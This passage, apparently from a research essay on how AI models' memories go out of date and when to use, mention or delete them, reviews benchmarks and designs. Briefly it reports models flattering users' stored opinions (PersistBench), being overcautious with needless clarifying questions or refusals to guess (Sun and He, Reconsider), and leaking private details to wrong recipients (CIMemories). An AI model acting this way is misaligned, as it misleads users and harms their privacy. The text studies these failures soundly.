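The half-life is the time after which the fact has a 50% chance of still being true. It equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the rate. If one couple in ten changes who pays the bills each year, as assumed earlier, the rate is 0.105 a year and the half-life is 6.6 years.

This formula has the same shape as MemoryBank's, but time runs from when the user last confirmed the fact. The assistant can't make an entry any truer by using it. The table applies the formula to the four facts with illustrative rates, which nobody has measured:

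| Entry | Rate per year | Half-life | After a week | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is taking antibiotics | 63 | 4 days | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Dana pays the bills | 0.105 | 6.6 years | Over 99% | 90% | 59% |
| The user doesn't drink | 0.2 | 3.5 years | Over 99% | 82% | 37% |
| The user is allergic to penicillin | 0.105 | 6.6 years | Over 99% | 90% | 59% |

The bills and the allergy have the same rate here, so they are equally likely to be true after five years. The assistant could reasonably stop assuming that Dana pays the bills, but it should still avoid suggesting penicillin, because a mistake could be dangerous. Its actions should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do as well as on the probability.

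The wording of an entry also affects the rate at which it becomes false. "The user doesn't drink" could become false tomorrow, but "the user drank heavily in 2025" has a rate of zero, because nothing can change what happened that year. If the assistant considers only whether the entry is still true, it will never have a reason to stop mentioning the heavy drinking, however much time passes.

A constant rate fits some of these facts badly. If the course of antibiotics lasts seven days, the entry is almost certainly true on the third day and almost certainly false on the eighth, but the formula gives probabilities of 59% and 25% that it is true. A fixed expiry date would be simpler and more accurate.

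For the entry about drinking, the rate probably falls with time, as the risk of rearrest does. Someone who has been sober for five years is less likely to relapse in the next month than someone who stopped last week. If the assistant assumed a constant rate, it would be too confident at first that the man was still sober, and too doubtful once he hadn't drunk for years.

For the entry about Dana, the rate can jump. After three years without news, the formula gives a 73% chance that Dana still pays the bills. Suppose the user then asks about one-bedroom flats. If people whose arrangement has ended are ten times as likely to ask this as people whose arrangement continues, the probability drops to 21%. A system that used only the entry's age would miss almost all of this change.

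One event can also make several stored facts outdated. The separation may change who pays the bills, where the user lives and who his emergency contact is, but a system that gives each fact its own half-life would treat these as unrelated. A few systems record the connections. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists one, StateMem, that tracks which stored facts depend on one another and which have replaced others.

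### Why permission needs its own field

Lowering an entry's score is an unreliable way to handle permission, because a high enough score for relevance or importance can outweigh any penalty in a sum. Suppose the assistant in the example about the infection subtracts 0.5 from the score of the bad year because the user no longer likes to hear about it. The score would fall from 2.2 to 1.7, and the bad year would still rank above the allergy. The user's wish not to hear about the bad year should hold however relevant that year is to the wedding menu.

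A single score also can't distinguish between holding an entry, using it silently and mentioning it. The user wants the assistant to leave wine out of his recipes without explaining why. If a low score kept the entry from the model, the assistant would start suggesting wine sauces, but if a high score let it through, the model could mention the bad year.

The reason for a low score matters too. The entry about antibiotics could score low because it is false, the one about the bad year because it is unwelcome, and the one about the allergy because the assistant has rarely needed it. Confirming that an entry is true should restore some entries, but not the one about Dana's salary, which the user is no longer entitled to use.

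Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) partly recognise this in *FSFM*. Their framework separates gradual decay from deletion that a user demands or a regulation requires, which takes effect immediately, whatever the memory's score. But deletion is only useful when the system shouldn't hold the entry at all. Elsewhere, the framework includes both compliance and emotional intensity as inputs to a single retention probability.

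Flexible rules are still appropriate for finding information. *SodaMem* notes that users often misremember dates, for example by saying "two months ago" about something from three months ago. It therefore ranks a memory higher if its date fits the question but doesn't exclude memories whose dates don't fit. If permission were treated as leniently, the assistant could mention a forbidden subject whenever it fitted the question well. Software should check permission first and then rank only the entries that pass.

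### A record for each entry

Each entry could therefore have fields for when the information is true, when it was recorded, its source, its purpose, what would end it, when to review it and what the assistant may do with it. The source includes who said it and in which conversation. If the entry is about someone other than the user, it should also name that person, because the user can't give permission on their behalf.

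On 12 January 2026, the assistant might fill in the main fields like this:

| Field | Antibiotics | Bills | Bad year | Allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The user is taking antibiotics from 12 to 18 January 2026 | Dana pays the bills | The user drank heavily in 2025, then stopped | The user is allergic to penicillin |
| Purpose | Dose reminders | The household budget | Support with sobriety; choosing food and drink | Safe medical advice |
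| Ending | 18 January 2026 | A separation, or a change in who pays | None for the fact; support ends when he no longer wants it | A medical test that rules it out |
| Next review | 18 January 2026 | January 2027 | July 2026 | January 2031 |
| Permitted uses | Use and mention during the course; later, only if he asks about past treatment | Use and mention to the user for budgeting | Use silently for food and drink; mention freely until July 2026, then only if he raises it | Use and mention whenever he asks about treatment |

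The endings include both dates and events, because only the antibiotics have an end date that anyone could know in advance. Permission has dates too, and the July date for the bad year is a default he could change at any time.

If the assistant asked him during a conversation whether he still wanted it to remember the bad year, it would be bringing that year up. It could instead mark the entry for review on the page where he manages his memories.

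Users won't fill in most of these fields, so a model would have to suggest the values. The record should show which values the user stated and which the model guessed, so that a guess never overrides what the user said.

Engram already stores a fact's dates, its source, a confidence score and a pointer to whatever it replaced, but not its purpose or permitted uses. *RaMem* (Yang, Kan and colleagues, 2026) shows why circumstances matter even when accuracy is the only goal. To infer what a user likes, a system has to distinguish a current preference from an earlier one or a temporary exception, such as giving up meat for a month. RaMem therefore stores when an event happened, the session in which the user discussed it and who took part. With GPT-4o, it scored 60 out of 100 on questions about time, against 57 for the best comparison system. The gain is small, and it may not come entirely from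 the stored details, because RaMem also changed how the system searches.

### Privacy rules in temporal logic

Software can check a record of permitted uses only if the record is written in a precise language. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth et al., 2006), Nissenbaum and three colleagues translated parts of her theory into temporal logic, which adds words such as "previously", "since" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Rules written this way can allow or forbid a flow of information depending on what people did before it or must do afterwards. The researchers found that the logic could express many of the privacy ideas in American laws on health, finance and children's data.

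One of these laws requires financial institutions that share customers' private information with unaffiliated companies to notify those customers. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a set of slides, explains that the notice can come before or after the sharing. In temporal logic, the rule is that if the bank shares the information, it has already notified the customer or eventually will. Because "eventually" has no deadline, a bank that hasn't sent the notice after ten years hasn't broken the rule as written, since it could still send one.

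Metric temporal logic solves this by adding lengths of time. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR?*, use it to write the right to erasure, for which the GDPR allows at most a month:

`deletion_request(entry) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] delete(entry)`

A consent rule can be written as a condition on past events. If a company relies on consent to use someone's data, the person must have already consented and not have withdrawn consent since. A program can check a company's log against rules like this and list each violation. Researchers tried this on a foundation's records of 587 grant applications, which contained 12,151 events from before the GDPR applied. Among other problems, they found eight applications that the applicants had withdrawn but the foundation had never deleted.

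The storage limitation rule cannot be checked in this way. It requires a company to delete data eventually but sets no date, so nobody can prove from a log that the company has broken it. Setting a retention period of n days makes the rule checkable, but n has to come from another source, such as the estimates of how long each type of information stays relevant.

Arfelt and colleagues had a similar problem with data minimisation. They tried a rule that a company must eventually use whatever it collects, but an airline will probably never use a passenger's emergency contact. The same rule would forbid an assistant from remembering a user's penicillin allergy until the user fell ill.

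A rule can set a maximum or a minimum age for the information an agent uses. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) gives examples of both. In one, a data centre may access a value only if it has collected or updated the value within the past week. In another, it may not access a value until 15 days after collection. A maximum age could make the antibiotics entry expire, and a minimum age could keep a surprise party secret until it was over.

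For three of the user's facts, the rules could be:

- `use(antibiotics) IMPLIES ONCE[0, 7 days] record(antibiotics)`
- `use(bills) IMPLIES (NOT separation) SINCE confirm(bills)`
- `mention(bad_year) IMPLIES ONCE[0, 1 hour] user_raises(drinking)`

The assistant may use the entry about antibiotics for a week after recording it. It may rely on the entry about Dana if the user has confirmed it and there has been no separation since. After July 2026, it may mention the bad year only if the user has brought up drinking in the past hour.

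These rules depend on an accurate log. If the user never tells the assistant about the separation, it won't be in the log, and the assistant can follow the second rule perfectly while giving him the wrong advice. Temporal logic also can't determine whether a question about alcohol-free wine counts as raising the subject of drinking, so someone or something else has to decide that.

### Inferences, summaries and changing norms

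A record controls only the entry it belongs to, and most memory systems also store text derived from their entries. MemoryBank writes a summary of each day, combines these into an overall summary and builds a portrait of the user's personality. It then gives the model the overall summary, the portrait and any memories that seem relevant. If the portrait describes the user as anxious partly because of what he said about drinking, restricting the original entry won't change the portrait.

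In both Zep and Engram, a fact that the system has correctly marked as ended, or as one not to mention, could still reach the model through a summary. Zep gives the model dates for each fact but only a name and a summary for each person or thing. In Wang's test, Engram supplied up to eight facts along with 28 summaries of past sessions and two passages from the original conversations, because Wang had found that facts alone lost too much detail.

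Keeping track of sources would help. When a character in *Generative Agents* draws a conclusion from its memories, the program stores pointers to the ones it used. An assistant could do the same and apply the strictest permission among the sources to anything it derived from them. But a user profile based on hundreds of conversations would then become unusable as soon as one of them could no longer be used. Rebuilding the profile without that conversation would be better, though it would take more work. ChatGPT's constantly rewritten memory summary would be especially hard to separate by source.

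Deletion is difficult for the same reason. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) uses ideas from cryptography to define what a company should do when someone asks it to delete data, and describes pitfalls even for companies that genuinely try to comply. A strict standard would require the store to look as if the user had never mentioned the fact. Deleting the current entry about Dana's salary would not meet this standard if the system kept earlier versions, the original messages or a budget based on the figure.

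The assistant might also work out a deleted fact again. Suppose the user has it delete the bad year but keep five years of recipes, none of which contain alcohol. A model that reads the recipes could easily conclude that he doesn't drink and guess why. No field in the deleted entry could prevent this, because the entry no longer exists. An instruction not to infer anything about his drinking might work better, but it would have to mention his drinking.

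The extra fields are personal information too. Anyone who reads "Mention only if he raises it" in the record can infer that the subject is sensitive. The software can limit this exposure by giving the model only what it needs for the task. For a wedding menu, the instruction "suggest dishes without alcohol" is enough, and the model can't quote the bad year if its input doesn't include it. But this instruction is derived from the bad year, so it needs its own record with a pointer to its source. Otherwise it could stay in force after he deleted the entry or started drinking wine again.

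Finally, the permissions in a record reflect the norms of the time it was written. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a description of a research project, gives the example of a classroom discussion board that follows educational privacy norms until online courses change those norms. The project's researchers want to model such changes with ideas from temporal logic. Until someone can do this reliably, a default that a company set in 2026 should be dated and reviewed, like the entries it governs.

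## How well AI agents notice that a memory is out of date

An end date in a memory record is useful only if the system notices that a fact has ended, and people rarely announce it.

*STALE*, a benchmark that researchers in Wuhan and Hong Kong published in May 2026, measures how often AI systems work out that a memory is out of date. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an early remark and a later one that implies, but doesn't state, that the first is no longer true. Language models wrote the remarks and people checked them. The researchers hid each pair among 50 conversations that together are as long as a novel.

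In half of the scenarios, both remarks are about the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the later remark is about something else but means the earlier fact is no longer true. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later says he broke his leg playing basketball. The entry about Dana is of this second kind, because the user's question about one-bedroom flats doesn't mention bills.

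Each scenario comes with three tests:

- **State resolution:** a direct question about the old fact, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- **Premise resistance:** a request that assumes the old fact, such as a bike maintenance plan for someone who rides every day.
- **Implicit policy adaptation:** an ordinary request that mentions neither remark but depends on the new one, such as a plan for this week's commute.

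The table gives the percentage of correct answers, for same-subject changes before the slash and for linked changes after it. The last four rows use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, alone or with added memory software.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
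| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| With Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| With LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| With CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested without extra software, was right 92% of the time when asked directly about a same-subject change, but only 30% of the time when the request assumed the old fact. This gap may matter less than it seems in private conversations, because users are unlikely to forget a change in their own lives, such as a broken leg. It matters more when the request comes from a colleague or another AI agent, who may not know about the change.

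Some of the answers marked as failures could have been reasonably cautious. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The user may have moved or may just be on holiday. When asked directly about the old fact, an agent could pass by saying it might be out of date, but when asked for practical help, it failed if its answer was too vague to reflect the new situation.

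### Finding the new fact and acting on the old one

These failures often happen even when the memory software retrieves the new remark. LightMem retrieved it for 67.8% of the practical requests, but 78.6% of the answers to those requests were still wrong. When the request assumed the old fact, 99% of the answers were wrong even though LightMem had retrieved the new remark.

The problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. In 60.5% of cases, the three existing entries it retrieved for comparison included the outdated one, but it identified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory with equal status. Zep performed even worse than LightMem, although it stores when each fact started and stopped being true.

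Old facts in a model's input can make its answers less accurate even when the correct fact comes first. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two setups that ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions and differed only in the text after it. When the model couldn't see dates, its accuracy differed by 65.6 percentage points between the two setups.

CUPMEM, a prototype by the *STALE* researchers, judges old entries when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It works in three steps:

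1. It extracts possible changes in the user's circumstances from each new conversation.
2. It searches for stored entries about the same subject, and for entries about other subjects that the change could affect. A language model decides whether to keep each one, retire it, replace it or mark the current state as unknown.
3. When the user asks something, it presents only the active entries as current facts, and blocks assumptions based on retired ones.

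If this worked in Dana's case, CUPMEM would check entries about the household after the conversation about flats and mark the bill arrangement as unknown. The assistant would then stop telling the user to check with Dana.

CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it relies on a fixed list of the areas of life that a change can affect. It also did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical requests, perhaps because a small model still had to turn the corrected memory into a sensible plan. A later test in *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. It ran CUPMEM with a larger Qwen model on a sample of the linked changes, adapted for teams of agents. CUPMEM scored 80.6% overall and 75% on practical requests, but used about two million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per scenario. The researchers' own method scored 58.9% with a quarter as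 many tokens.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, offer another reason practical requests are hard. A list of weekend ideas can depend on the outdated assumption that the user lives in Seattle without containing that claim, so a program that checks each claim in the draft answer will miss it. When they had GPT-5.5 check drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of answers to practical requests. Their system therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the draft fits each change.

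### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced those in the table, and the latest ones seem to have no published *STALE* scores. The closest result is for Claude Sonnet 5, which Sun and He tested on all 400 scenarios. It scored 39.5% without their checks and 73.6% with them. The 39.5% isn't fairly comparable with Gemini's 55.2%, because Sonnet received only short extracts from the conversations, and the search that chose them found both remarks in only about 58% of cases.

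When nothing had changed, the full system still rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to add a question for the user. Most of these questions were unnecessary. A version that only repaired outdated answers rewrote 3% and scored 72.3%.

Recent models had mixed results in other tests. *Evaluating memory in production agents*, the software company Letta's own evaluation, reports that Claude Opus 5 removed stale entries without prompting, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth dated correction beneath three earlier ones. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, which includes spot checks of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, calls its results on months of changing information "humbling".

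AI agents still have particular trouble with changes that affect more than one fact. *MEME* tested six memory systems on 100 invented histories. On average, they correctly answered 2.9% of questions where a change in one fact altered another, and 1.4% where the right response was that an earlier answer had become uncertain. Most stronger models didn't solve the problem, although Claude Opus 4.7 with a file-based memory partly did.

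A system that reacts too strongly could discard facts that are still true. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tries to prevent this by checking whether each related entry would still hold if the changed fact were false. The system keeps entries that have other support. For example, "Dana pays the bills" might depend on the couple living together, but Dana's birthday doesn't. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, the system identified affected entries better than their version of CUPMEM did. Its lead was 6.9 points for direct consequences and 26 points for consequences at least three steps away.

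### When the filter makes a mistake

Once a system has labeled a stored statement as outdated, it can leave that statement out of the model's input. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested how wrong labels affect accuracy. The test used three models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 530 questions, each with about ten stored statements. With perfect labels, removing outdated statements raised accuracy by 17.5 to 23.4 points. On a set of 204 questions with about half the labels wrong, removing the statements labeled outdated lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

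With Claude Haiku 4.5, a filter with a 40% error rate still improved accuracy by 10.7 points if it wrongly kept outdated facts, but the benefit disappeared if it wrongly removed current ones. This is plausible because a model given both an old and a new address can still choose the right one, but not if the filter has removed it.

Keeping everything and attaching labels was also risky. With enough wrong labels, GPT-4o-mini did 11.8 points worse than with no labels. Vinayaka therefore recommends keeping statements without labels unless developers have tested how often their filter removes facts needed to answer a question.

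This advice is sensible for the penicillin allergy, but it doesn't carry over to the bad year of drinking, because the test counts only wrong answers, not unwelcome ones. Deletion benchmarks instead measure whether information is really gone after a system has removed it.

### True memories in the wrong place

PersistBench, by Pulipaka and colleagues, tests memories that may be accurate. The median failure rate for irrelevant memories was 53%, with models ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for one Qwen model. The researchers counted a case as a failure if any of three answers went wrong, so the rate for a single answer would be lower.

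The benchmark also has 200 cases in which a stored belief could make the model too agreeable. For example, an assistant has stored that a user thinks university is a waste of money, and the user asks a neutral question about graduates' earnings. The answer should depend on the evidence, not on the user's opinion. The median failure rate on these cases was 97%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the time. Old beliefs could make this worse, since the assistant might keep agreeing with an opinion the user gave up years ago.

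Using fewer memories reduced both problems but made the assistants less helpful. Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. At the strictest setting, failures from unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero, but the models failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. An assistant filtering this way could easily miss the penicillin allergy if the user asked about a sore throat without mentioning medicine.

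*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used contextual integrity to judge what models disclose to other people. The models were given invented profiles, each with about 147 personal details, and asked to write to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. In one message, a model told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence. In another, a model told a loan officer about the user's weight loss.

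Of the details that GPT-5 should have withheld from someone, it revealed 25% to the wrong recipient at least once over five attempts at each task. It included only 57% of the details that the messages needed. GPT-4o wrongly revealed less, 15%, but included only 44% of the necessary details. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-5 shared less of both kinds of detail. With one attempt per task, the share of details that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, so a low error rate per message can still expose many personal details over time.

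Training may help more than instructions. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model revealed about 26% of inappropriate details across 48 tasks before training and less than 5% afterward. This suggests models can learn to apply norms about who should receive information, though not necessarily norms about its age.

### Truth, relevance and permission

Most of these benchmarks test truth, and the others test relevance or permission without making age the reason for a change:

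| Benchmark or study | What it mainly tests | What makes a memory unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| *STALE* | Truth | A later remark implies a change |
| *StaleBench* | Truth | A newer fact replaces it |
| *MEME* | Truth | It changes, or a fact it depends on does |
| Wang and colleagues | Truth | It loses the support of another fact |
| Vinayaka | Truth | A later statement replaces it, or its stated period ends |
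| Pulipaka and colleagues | Relevance | The question doesn't call for it |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Permission and relevance | It doesn't suit the recipient or task |

Two other benchmarks partly overlap these categories. *MemConflict* (2026) tests truth, but also whether a system identifies when a fact that holds only under certain conditions applies. *BenchPreS* tests whether models leave a user's stored preferences out of messages where social norms make them inappropriate, which is mostly a matter of permission.

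None of these studies varies a memory's age while keeping its truth and relevance fixed. *STALE* includes dates, but its memories become outdated only through a later remark. *STALE* instructed the model that wrote its scenarios to avoid fleeting states, which rules out cases like a week of antibiotics. It also timed the questions so that the later remark would still apply, so none of them is about whether a broken leg has healed. Vinayaka includes facts that end on a stated date, but these become false, so they test truth rather than age alone.

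The labels in *CIMemories* would also be hard to extend to old information. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each detail from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and scored only the details on which all three agreed. This is a reasonable way to find clear violations, but it would discard many of the cases that matter most here, because people probably disagree about whether an assistant may mention, for example, a panic attack from ten years ago.

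### A test that varies only age

A suitable test could use two versions of the case of the man who stopped drinking, which differ only in whether he told his assistant about his bad year one year ago or ten years ago. In both, the assistant has a dated entry about the bad year, and he asks for help with a wedding menu. He said the day before that he still doesn't drink, so the entry is still true and is equally relevant to the menu in both versions. The conversations in between are the same, but their dates are further apart in the ten-year version.

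The researchers would then vary how he sees his past. In half of the versions he still counts his sober days, and in the other half he has said that the bad year is behind him. They would show each version to a different group of people, so that nobody could guess the purpose by comparing ages, and ask whether the assistant may mention the bad year. The answers might look like this, with invented numbers:

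| | Told one year ago | Told ten years ago |
|---|---|---|
| He still counts his sober days | 80% approve | 75% approve |
| He says it is behind him | 35% approve | 30% approve |

Here, nine more years reduce approval by 5 percentage points, while his change of outlook reduces it by 45. Age would then be mostly a proxy for personal change. If approval in the top row instead fell from 80% to 40%, age would matter to people in its own right.

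The researchers would give AI models each of the four versions many times. They would record how often a model mentioned the bad year and, separately, whether it left wine out of the menu. A model that mentioned the bad year in 60% of its answers to every version would be ignoring both his outlook and the age of the entry. A model that never mentioned it but suggested wine sauces would have protected his feelings while failing to use information he wanted it to use. To test whether a model keeps the entry, the researchers could ask it to review its stored entries and see whether it deletes this one.

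The test would also need cases where the model should use old information, since otherwise a model could do well by simply avoiding it. The model should bring up the penicillin allergy whenever the user asks about treating an infection, whether he mentioned it last week or ten years ago. It should be more willing to mention a surprise party once the party is over. The researchers should also run each case with the dates removed, because many memory systems lose them, and a model can't account for a memory's age without its date.

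Where people disagree about whether the model should mention something, the researchers could keep the case and compare the share of people who approve with how often the model mentions it. The two numbers needn't match. If 30% of people would welcome a reminder of a bad year, an assistant that knows nothing else about its user should probably never bring it up unless the user does.

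## Choosing between using, asking, setting aside and deleting

An assistant that suspects an entry is out of date has five options. It can use the entry silently, mention it with its date, ask whether it still holds, set it aside (keep it but stop using it), or delete it. Each suits a different kind of outdatedness:

| Response | When it fits | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use silently | Permission to mention has lapsed, but the entry is true and relevant | Leaving wine out of recipes | The user can't correct what he can't see |
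| Mention with its date | The entry is relevant but may be factually outdated | "In 2026 you said you were allergic to penicillin" | An unwanted reminder |
| Ask | The entry may be factually outdated, and a mistake would matter | "Who pays the bills at the moment?" | The question can also be a reminder |
| Set aside | The entry is no longer relevant, but could be again | The finished course of antibiotics | The company still holds it |
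| Delete | Permission to hold has lapsed | A friend's diagnosis, after the get-well present | Nobody can undo it, and traces remain |

The same entry may need different treatment in different conversations. The man who stopped drinking wants his assistant to use what it knows about his bad year when it suggests recipes, without mentioning it, and to set that information aside when he asks about his taxes.

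General caution isn't enough to make this choice well, because an agent must also recognize when a memory would help. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did best at keeping stored facts and beliefs from distorting answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on 100 further cases where a memory should have helped. The two skills were only weakly related across models.

### Reconsider and the interviews behind it

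*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) examines this choice in AI companions, which people use for company, role-play and advice. The researchers interviewed 14 users, six in an exploratory round and eight about times when a companion had remembered something, forgotten it or brought it up unprompted.

Some complaints were about how old the information was. One participant didn't want a companion to keep a passing mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". Another's companion was still acting on a cold from weeks earlier. Other complaints were about timing. Two days after a user's low mood, a companion asked "are you okay?" while the user was happily singing karaoke. Another user asked for an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things, because the companion put an old preference ahead of a new choice.

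Participants were also disappointed when companions didn't use what they had been told. One liked it when a character repeated a familiar gesture, putting the user's hand in his pocket, without announcing that he remembered it. One participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and three others talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting what it had stored. Nobody objected to being asked, but Guo and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean everyone wants to be asked.

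They turned these findings into Reconsider, a set of instructions that a developer adds to a model's input. For each stored item, the model has to make five checks in order:

1. **Validity:** whom the item is about, when it dates from, and whether it still holds.
2. **Boundary and permission:** whether the user allows this use now. A ban on mentioning something also rules out hints.
3. **Marginal value:** whether leaving the item out would make the answer worse.
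4. **Present justification:** why this is the right moment.
5. **Scope:** whether the item supports the conclusion. One bad night doesn't define a personality.

A strong result on one check can't make up for failing another, so a forbidden subject stays forbidden however relevant it is. The model then handles each item in one of four ways: ignoring it, letting it shape the answer implicitly, mentioning it explicitly, or asking first. Deletion isn't an option because Reconsider only affects how the model writes an answer.

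The researchers wrote 80 scenarios based on the second round of interviews. Five models answered each scenario twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief general rules, which gave 400 pairs of answers. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, then compared the answers without knowing which was which:

| Judge | Preferred Reconsider | Preferred the brief rules | Couldn't distinguish | Net lead |
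|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Pro | 36.5% | 21.3% | 42.3% | 15.3 points |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.8% | 28.0% | 21.3% | 22.8 points |

In one scenario, a user who had worried about an exam for two weeks wanted to celebrate finishing it. With the brief rules, DeepSeek's model brought up the user's sleeplessness and fear of failing by suggesting they put them aside. With Reconsider, it mentioned only "recent tension" and moved on to food and films. But Reconsider could also make a model too cautious. When a user was losing sleep over "that thing", Grok with Reconsider refused to guess what it was. With the brief rules, Grok suggested the two stored worries, and both judges preferred that answer.

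Reconsider's lead was clear for DeepSeek and Gemini but not for Claude, and the judges disagreed about GPT. When both judges picked a winner, they picked the same one only 68% of the time. Much of the lead may come from Reconsider's general advice on conversation. Guo and colleagues removed the parts about memory and compared this version with the full one on DeepSeek and Claude. The full version led by only 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other, compared with its lead of about 20 points over the brief rules on the same two models.

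AI judges are also poor substitutes for users. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written using stored memories about them and one without. The researchers chose pairs in which memory made a substantial difference. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of cases and the one without in 41.9%. When the instructions pushed the model to personalise, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, but an AI judge chose it 67%.

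A bias towards memory probably doesn't explain Reconsider's lead, since Reconsider tells models to leave out memories they don't need. The bigger problem is that the AI judge agreed with people in only 58% of cases, while always choosing the answer without memory would have matched them in 55%. Reconsider's results are therefore weak evidence of what users would prefer. Guo and colleagues plan to have experienced companion users judge the same 400 pairs.

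### A rule for mentioning a memory

Reconsider's third and fourth checks require weighing what a mention could do for the user against how it could hurt. A simple rule makes this explicit. Let p be the chance that the user would welcome the mention, B the benefit if so, and H the harm if not. The assistant should mention the memory only if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

This is the same as requiring p to be greater than H ÷ (B + H). The table applies the rule with invented numbers, on a scale where 1 is a slightly better or worse answer:

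| Situation | p | B | H | p × B | (1 − p) × H | Mention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bad year, when he asks in the third month how to get through a party | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The bad year, when he asks in the fifth year for a wedding menu | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | No |
| The bad year, when he says in the fifth year that he is tempted to drink | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0.4 | Yes |
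| The penicillin allergy, when he asks in the fifth year about an infection | 0.59 | 100 | 1 | 59 | 0.41 | Yes |

For the wedding menu, the assistant would need to be more than 80% sure that he would welcome the reminder, but for the allergy, just over 1% would be enough. The 59% is the earlier illustrative estimate of the chance that the allergy entry is still true after five years. Using it here assumes that he would welcome the mention only if the entry is still true. The entry about drinking is the same age in the second and third rows, but what he asks changes both the benefit of mentioning it and the chance that he wants to hear about it.

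Using the entry without mentioning it needs a separate calculation, because it depends on whether the entry is still true rather than on whether he wants to hear it. The constant-rate formula gave a 37% chance that he still doesn't drink after five years, which is probably too low. If leaving wine out of the sauces brings a benefit of 10 when he doesn't drink and a loss of 1 when he does, the expected benefit is 3.7 and the expected loss is 0.63. The assistant should therefore leave the wine out without saying why.

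The rule applies only if the user hasn't forbidden the mention, and harm to other people counts as well as harm to the user. A reminder of Dana's old salary might bother Dana even if the user welcomes it.

Companies could estimate p from users' reactions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a small statistical model trained on 291 clear preferences. It predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on with 72.8% accuracy, rising to 88.8% on the quarter of cases where it was most confident. But its two strongest predictors were how many more headings the answer with memory had and how much longer it was, so it partly measured a taste for long, well-organised answers. The paper also warns against treating a predicted preference as consent.

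### Why asking has a cost

When p is uncertain, asking can still do harm, because "Do you mind if I take your drinking into account?" brings up the drinking. Suppose the question does slightly less harm than a plain mention, 3 instead of 4, because it gives him a choice. With a 70% chance that the question is unwelcome, the expected harm is 2.1, more than the most the assistant can expect to gain for one menu, 0.3.

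Asking looks more worthwhile if the answer also applies to later conversations. If his agreement would improve 20 of them by 1 each, the expected benefit rises to 6. A refusal brings no benefit, because the assistant would have stayed silent anyway. But people predict their own future preferences poorly, as Bauer and colleagues found with Facebook posts, so an answer given today may not hold for all 20 conversations.

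Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a permission question can be an unwanted reminder, so their ask-first mode allows one question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal what the model remembers. They haven't tested whether this works, and such a question can be hard to phrase. A user who is asked "May I use something you told me a few years ago?" doesn't know enough to decide, and may be left wondering what it was.

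It is often better to ask about the present. "Is there anything you'd like to leave out of the menu?" lets him choose whether to mention alcohol. "Who pays the bills at the moment?" works whether or not he and Dana are still together. The assistant should, however, mention the penicillin allergy by name, because "Do you have any allergies?" relies on him to remember it.

Even harmless questions become tiresome if they come with every answer. Guo and colleagues tell the model to ask only about items that would plausibly help. The agent can leave other checks for the user's memory page.

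### Whether a visible date is enough

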